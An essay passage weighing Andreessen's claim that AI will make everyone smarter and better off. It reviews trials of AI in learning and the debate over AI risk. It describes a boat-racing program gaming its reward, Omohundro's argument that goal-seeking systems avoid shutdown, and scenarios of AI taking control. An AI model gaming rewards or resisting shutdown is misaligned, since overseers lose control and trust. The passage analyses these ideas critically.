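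### Better ability without it

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils at a Turkish high school GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, and pupils with a tutor version, which gave hints designed by teachers, solved 127% more. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. The chat group did worse than pupils who had never had AI, by 0.19 standard deviations according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The tutor group did about the same as pupils who had never had AI, so the hints removed the harm, but solving far more problems in practice didn't make the pupils better at solving them alone.

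Contractor and Reyes got a more encouraging result from their experiment. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others, and a week later they were still 0.21 ahead. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules. Without the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but the gain after a week is less certain statistically.

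The students who mostly had the AI write for them handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better, but they had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. Only about 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, worked this way, and they had chosen to do so. This is therefore weak evidence, though it fits the Turkish result, in which pupils could get answers without doing the thinking.

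The largest trial, which is also one of the most positive, covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and technology courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked university teachers to design AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to start using them at once or a term later. Starting at once raised students' scores on supervised exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59.

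Li and colleagues credit the teachers, who knew their students and mostly made them attempt a problem before seeing an answer. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the undergraduates who learned more in Contractor and Reyes's experiment had plain ChatGPT, and most of them used it to explain things. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that results depend jointly on the technology, its design and how people use it.

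Studies of workers are just as mixed. When the support agents' AI system went down, those who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests that they had learned from its advice. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment in which senior patent lawyers did better unassisted work after using an AI drafting tool, but junior ones did not. In another experiment, programmers had to learn an unfamiliar code library, and those who had AI help did much worse on a later test without it.

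Even the good results are narrower than a gain in intelligence. Learning 0.3 standard deviations more statistics is well worthwhile, but it is a gain in one subject. General intelligence helps with many tasks, including ones a person has never practised, and these trials didn't test for such a broad benefit. They were also too short to measure effects on health or lifespan.

### A tutor for every child

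Andreessen promises that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate ...", as Prakash (2023) quoted him in Fortune. In his 2026 interview on Lenny's Podcast, he cited "Bloom's 2 Sigma effect" as evidence, saying that one-on-one tutoring takes a child from the 50th percentile to the 99th. He argued that only the rich could afford such tutoring until now, and that AI can offer it to everyone, probably alongside ordinary school.

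In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutored pupils scored about two standard deviations above pupils in ordinary classes, which would put the average tutored pupil at the 98th percentile of those classes. He relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, which lasted about three weeks. The tutored pupils also had to master each unit before starting the next, with extra tests and corrections. Classes taught that way without individual tutors gained about one standard deviation, so tutoring itself accounted for perhaps half of the effect.

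Later research has found much smaller gains. Contractor and Reyes cite a pooled estimate of 0.29 standard deviations for structured human tutoring, which would move an average pupil to about the 61st percentile. They put the average across 14 other experiments on AI and learning at 0.19, or the 58th percentile. AI may therefore already provide a good part of the benefit of human tutoring at a tiny fraction of the cost. Andreessen could make this strong argument for AI tutors without relying on Bloom.

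The best results for AI tutors are impressive. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes an experiment in which 194 physics undergraduates learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active lesson in class. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues offered randomly chosen secondary pupils six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft's Copilot and a teacher to guide them. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. But the other pupils got no extra sessions, so the gain includes any effect that extra English sessions with a teacher would have had without Copilot.

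There is less evidence from ordinary schools, where most children would use an AI tutor. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) notes that researchers have run very few thorough evaluations of products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) calls the evidence on AI systems built for school science courses comparatively sparse. Getting children to use an AI tutor may also be harder than building one, whereas a human tutor who comes every week at least gets the child to sit down. Even in the successful university trial by Li and colleagues, one instructor observed that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

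## How the claim was used against warnings about AI, and the replies

Andreessen told Ben Thompson that he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023). He makes his claim about intelligence before he answers any of the warnings, and the claim makes caution look harmful. If AI will improve health, income and nearly everything else, then people suffer for every year it is delayed. Andreessen ends his opening case by calling the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves".

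He went further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), where he wrote that smart people and smart societies do better on virtually every measure, and that deaths a delayed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

Slowing AI down could be justified even if the delay led to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points. Andreessen therefore also has to show that the risk is close to zero, and most of his case against the "doomers" is an attempt to do so.

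### Moral panic and category error

Andreessen first compares the alarm about AI to earlier panics over electric lighting, cars and radio, though he concedes that a panic can contain a legitimate worry and that some new technologies have led to bad outcomes. He then considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the last.

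Andreessen's evidence for the pattern is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about technology. Jacobs asks in his notes whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would cause harm and, if so, where they appear in the archive. It's a good question, because we can't work out how often warnings are wrong from a collection that includes only the wrong ones.

Andreessen then sorts the people calling for regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from rules that keep out competitors. The names come from Prohibition, which both preachers and illegal liquor sellers had reason to support. He expects the Bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 crisis. This is a reasonable worry about regulation, but it doesn't depend on whether IQ predicts anything, and it has no bearing on whether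 AI is dangerous.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will kill off humanity a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He adds that those who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when the danger is getting close.

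### The Senate statement

On 24 October 2023 Andreessen took part in the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised to advise senators on AI. His written statement repeats the sentence about social science almost word for word. In it, he also opposed licensing for AI developers and asked for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, to stay free of regulation.

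The senators also heard from the other side that day, when Tegmark (2023) offered five policy recommendations in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*. Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

The claim about intelligence doesn't provide enough support for a policy statement. A licence might do harm by delaying useful products, but research on IQ can't show how much harm or whether the licence would prevent something worse. Andreessen has since gained a more direct way to influence government. *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

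### Critics of the premise

Few of Andreessen's critics dispute the psychological research on intelligence. Jacobs and a writer for Wired question the conclusions he draws from it, while others ignore the claim about intelligence and criticize only what he says about AI's risks.

Jacobs complains that the passage leaves out the harm people do with intelligence. The best reply is that Andreessen discusses these harms later. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He could add that, on balance, the record of human intelligence is very good.

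That works for harms that people can recover from, but less well for nuclear weapons, where a single failure could outweigh centuries of gains. Andreessen mocks Robert Oppenheimer's "hand-wringing" over having built them, and says they helped end one world war and prevented another. Jacobs answers that they could still kill people on a scale we can barely imagine. Andreessen may be right about the past 80 years, but that record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

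Jacobs also points out that Andreessen calls AI infinitely patient and compassionate when he is praising it, but only code that wants nothing when others fear it. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" describes how the machine behaves. A chatbot can answer the same question 50 times without sounding irritated, and the user benefits whether or not it feels anything.

I think that reply succeeds, but it is costly for him.

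If behaviour is enough to make a machine compassionate, it is also enough to give it goals. A chess program feels no desire to win, but its opponents play best when they assume it is trying to.

The Wired writer questioned whether AI is heading towards an ideal form of human intelligence. Andreessen's eighteen outcomes come from studies of people, who tend to be good at many mental tasks if they are good at one, whereas a machine may be superb at some tasks and poor at others that a person would find easy. Andreessen can answer that a tool needn't resemble a mind to be useful, as calculators show. But then the case for AI depends on what the tool does for people, and the IQ studies are no longer evidence for it.

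### Critics of "AI doesn't want"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen and agreed with much of the essay, replied within days that it doesn't engage with misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its makers intended. People can lose control of a machine even if they build, own and operate it. Patel pointed out that the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down.

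Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture capital firm, makes a similar complaint. Its author admires Andreessen for his work on the browser but says he psychoanalyses worried people instead of answering them. Jacobs agrees, though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He thinks telling people they are in a cult doesn't answer the question of whether AI will kill us all.

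One of Patel's readers defended Andreessen better than the essay does. The reader argued that nuclear bombs exist and viruses demonstrably spread, while an AI that escapes human control has only been imagined. By the same reasoning, we don't regulate lasers in case somebody builds one that burns through the Earth's core. This was a serious objection in 2023, and it put the burden of proof on the people predicting disaster.

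Another reader disputed the claim that AI has no goals. Developers train a language model by adjusting it to reduce its errors, and it picks up grammar, logic and problem solving that nobody programmed in. It could pick up unwanted aims in the same way. That doesn't show that it will, or that the aims would be dangerous. But in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will do better at it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A system that can plan could therefore seek resources and avoid being switched off without a survival instinct from evolution.

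In a small example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race, so it kept circling, even as it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It presumably had no wants in the human sense, but it still pursued a goal its makers hadn't intended.

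### Who holds the lever

If people built civilisation with their intelligence, something more intelligent might take control of it. This worry is much older than Andreessen's essay. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip our powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas. He thought our fate might likewise come to depend on superintelligence, by which he meant AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

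The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris starts from almost the same premise as Andreessen. In a 2016 TED talk, Harris called intelligence our most valuable resource, because we need it either to produce or to protect everything we value. He argued that we will therefore keep improving AI until it surpasses us, and that it might then treat us as we treat ants, which we don't hate but kill when they are in the way of a building.

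Harris and Andreessen debated AI on Harris's podcast in 2023. According to Summify, a service that summarises recordings, one criticism raised was that Bostrom's book defines intelligence vaguely and dwells on doomsday without distinguishing between types of AI. Andreessen presumably made this criticism, and it is partly fair, since Bostrom was writing before anyone had built a large language model. But Andreessen doesn't define intelligence in his essay either.

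Summify also says Andreessen believes in the "constrained vision", economist Thomas Sowell's term for the view that human nature has fixed limits and every policy involves trade-offs. That view fits his distrust of regulators better than his promise of infinitely helpful machines.

The comparison with gorillas overstates what intelligence alone can do, which helps Andreessen's case. Humans were about as intelligent 50,000 years ago as they are now, but they didn't yet dominate the planet. That took many generations of accumulating knowledge, tools and institutions, so a more intelligent AI wouldn't automatically gain the same power. However, an AI would start with most of humanity's written knowledge, and its developers are already giving it tools.

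### The same research, used the other way

Andreessen gave a different answer in October 2025, when he and his co-founder Ben Horowitz closed their firm's Runtime conference with a conversation, released as a16z's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025). The host raised the idea that higher intelligence will inevitably dominate lower intelligence. According to DataFunTalk's digest of the event, *Do AIs Really Have Creativity?*, Andreessen thought this was easy to disprove. He said that experts with high IQs often work for generalists with average ones, and that groups can be less intelligent than their average member.

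He also returned to the research on life outcomes, this time stressing how much the correlation of 0.4 leaves unexplained. DataFunTalk and TeamDay report that he applied that figure to income and life satisfaction, for which Strenze found much weaker links. Lower correlations would support his 2025 argument but weaken his 2023 one.

The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other, because intelligence could help a little in every area of life without being decisive in any of them. But if a correlation of 0.4 is too weak to suggest that a superintelligence would gain dangerous power, it is also too weak to support the prediction that everyone's life will get "much, much better".

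Andreessen could say that intelligence does more for people than for machines because people have ambitions and machines don't. That may be true, but it repeats the category-error argument, and the correlation between intelligence and life outcomes gives it no further support. His firm, a16z, hasn't dropped the earlier argument. In January 2026 it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he argues that AI can dramatically amplify human potential and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

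A correlation among humans is also very weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range. Suppose the 0.4 correlation were correct and the trend stayed linear beyond that range. Someone with an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above average, could expect outcomes four standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 30,000 reaches. They would do better than someone of average IQ about 99.9% of the time, compared with 62% for someone with an IQ of 115.

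That calculation shows only that a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with near-total dominance by a much more intelligent being. It is not a reliable forecast, since no one has an IQ of 250 and the trend could easily change at that level. The correlation is modest partly because people are so similar to one another. Differences in intelligence between gorillas may have little effect on which gorilla leads the group, but we can't infer from this how gorillas will fare against humans.

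### Can a leader be too clever?

The keynote also included a claim that, in TeamDay's version, the US military found that a leader whose IQ is more than one standard deviation above or below the followers' has "a real problem". Horowitz and Andreessen took this as a sign that a vastly intelligent AI might be too alien to lead people.

Neither summary names a study. The US military does give recruits a set of tests called the ASVAB, but it uses them to decide who can enlist and which jobs they can do. The claim resembles an older one about children. In a book published in 1942, the psychologist Leta Hollingworth wrote that leadership tends to break down when leader and followers differ by more than about 30 IQ points, or roughly two standard deviations.

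Better evidence supports a different limit. John Antonakis and colleagues found that ratings of managers peaked at an IQ of about 120. They were testing psychologist Dean Simonton's theory that the ideal leader scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, so a leader just beyond the keynote's limit would be close to the ideal. The study measured how others perceived leaders, and in Strenze's collection intelligence is more closely related to a group's productivity than to its leader's ratings.

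The explanation in the keynote was that very intelligent leaders lose their "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Yet leadership and "understanding others' perspectives" are both among the eighteen outcomes that Andreessen said in 2023 were better for smarter people. Both statements could be true if the benefit reverses at very high intelligence, but he would need evidence of that.

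It is also doubtful that AI has this weakness. TeamDay reports that a speaker in the same conversation said language models can now accurately reproduce a focus group of real people. If so, they can predict fairly well what people think, even if they work very differently from human minds.

### Intelligence and power

In May 2026 Patel, who had criticised the 2023 essay, made a more careful version of the keynote's argument. Someone had asked him what intelligence was, and he had said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that by that definition Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point. He had defined intelligence as power, so it was trivially true that the most intelligent being would be the most powerful.

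If intelligence instead means skill with abstract problems, which is closer to what IQ tests measure, the most powerful people clearly aren't the most intelligent. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. AI companies are training their systems to be good at work such as coding, and Patel doesn't think this kind of skill leads very directly to power.

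This is a better argument than the one based on a correlation of 0.4, because it explains why clever people so often work for less clever ones. Laws, contracts and ownership maintain that arrangement, and they might also keep AI under human control for as long as people can enforce them.

Patel's readers had good replies. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can matter even if presidents aren't the smartest people in the country, since candidates also need charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk. Another reader thought the real danger comes when high intelligence is combined with resources, access and weak moral constraints. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

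Patel's own conclusion isn't especially reassuring either. Following Garett Jones, he argues that intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, without any single AI outwitting humanity.

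One reader replied that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share its memories with the copies, which Trevithick couldn't do. If it takes a group to turn intelligence into power, AI may be better placed to gain power than any human genius has been, and people could lose control of the economy to firms that never broke a law.
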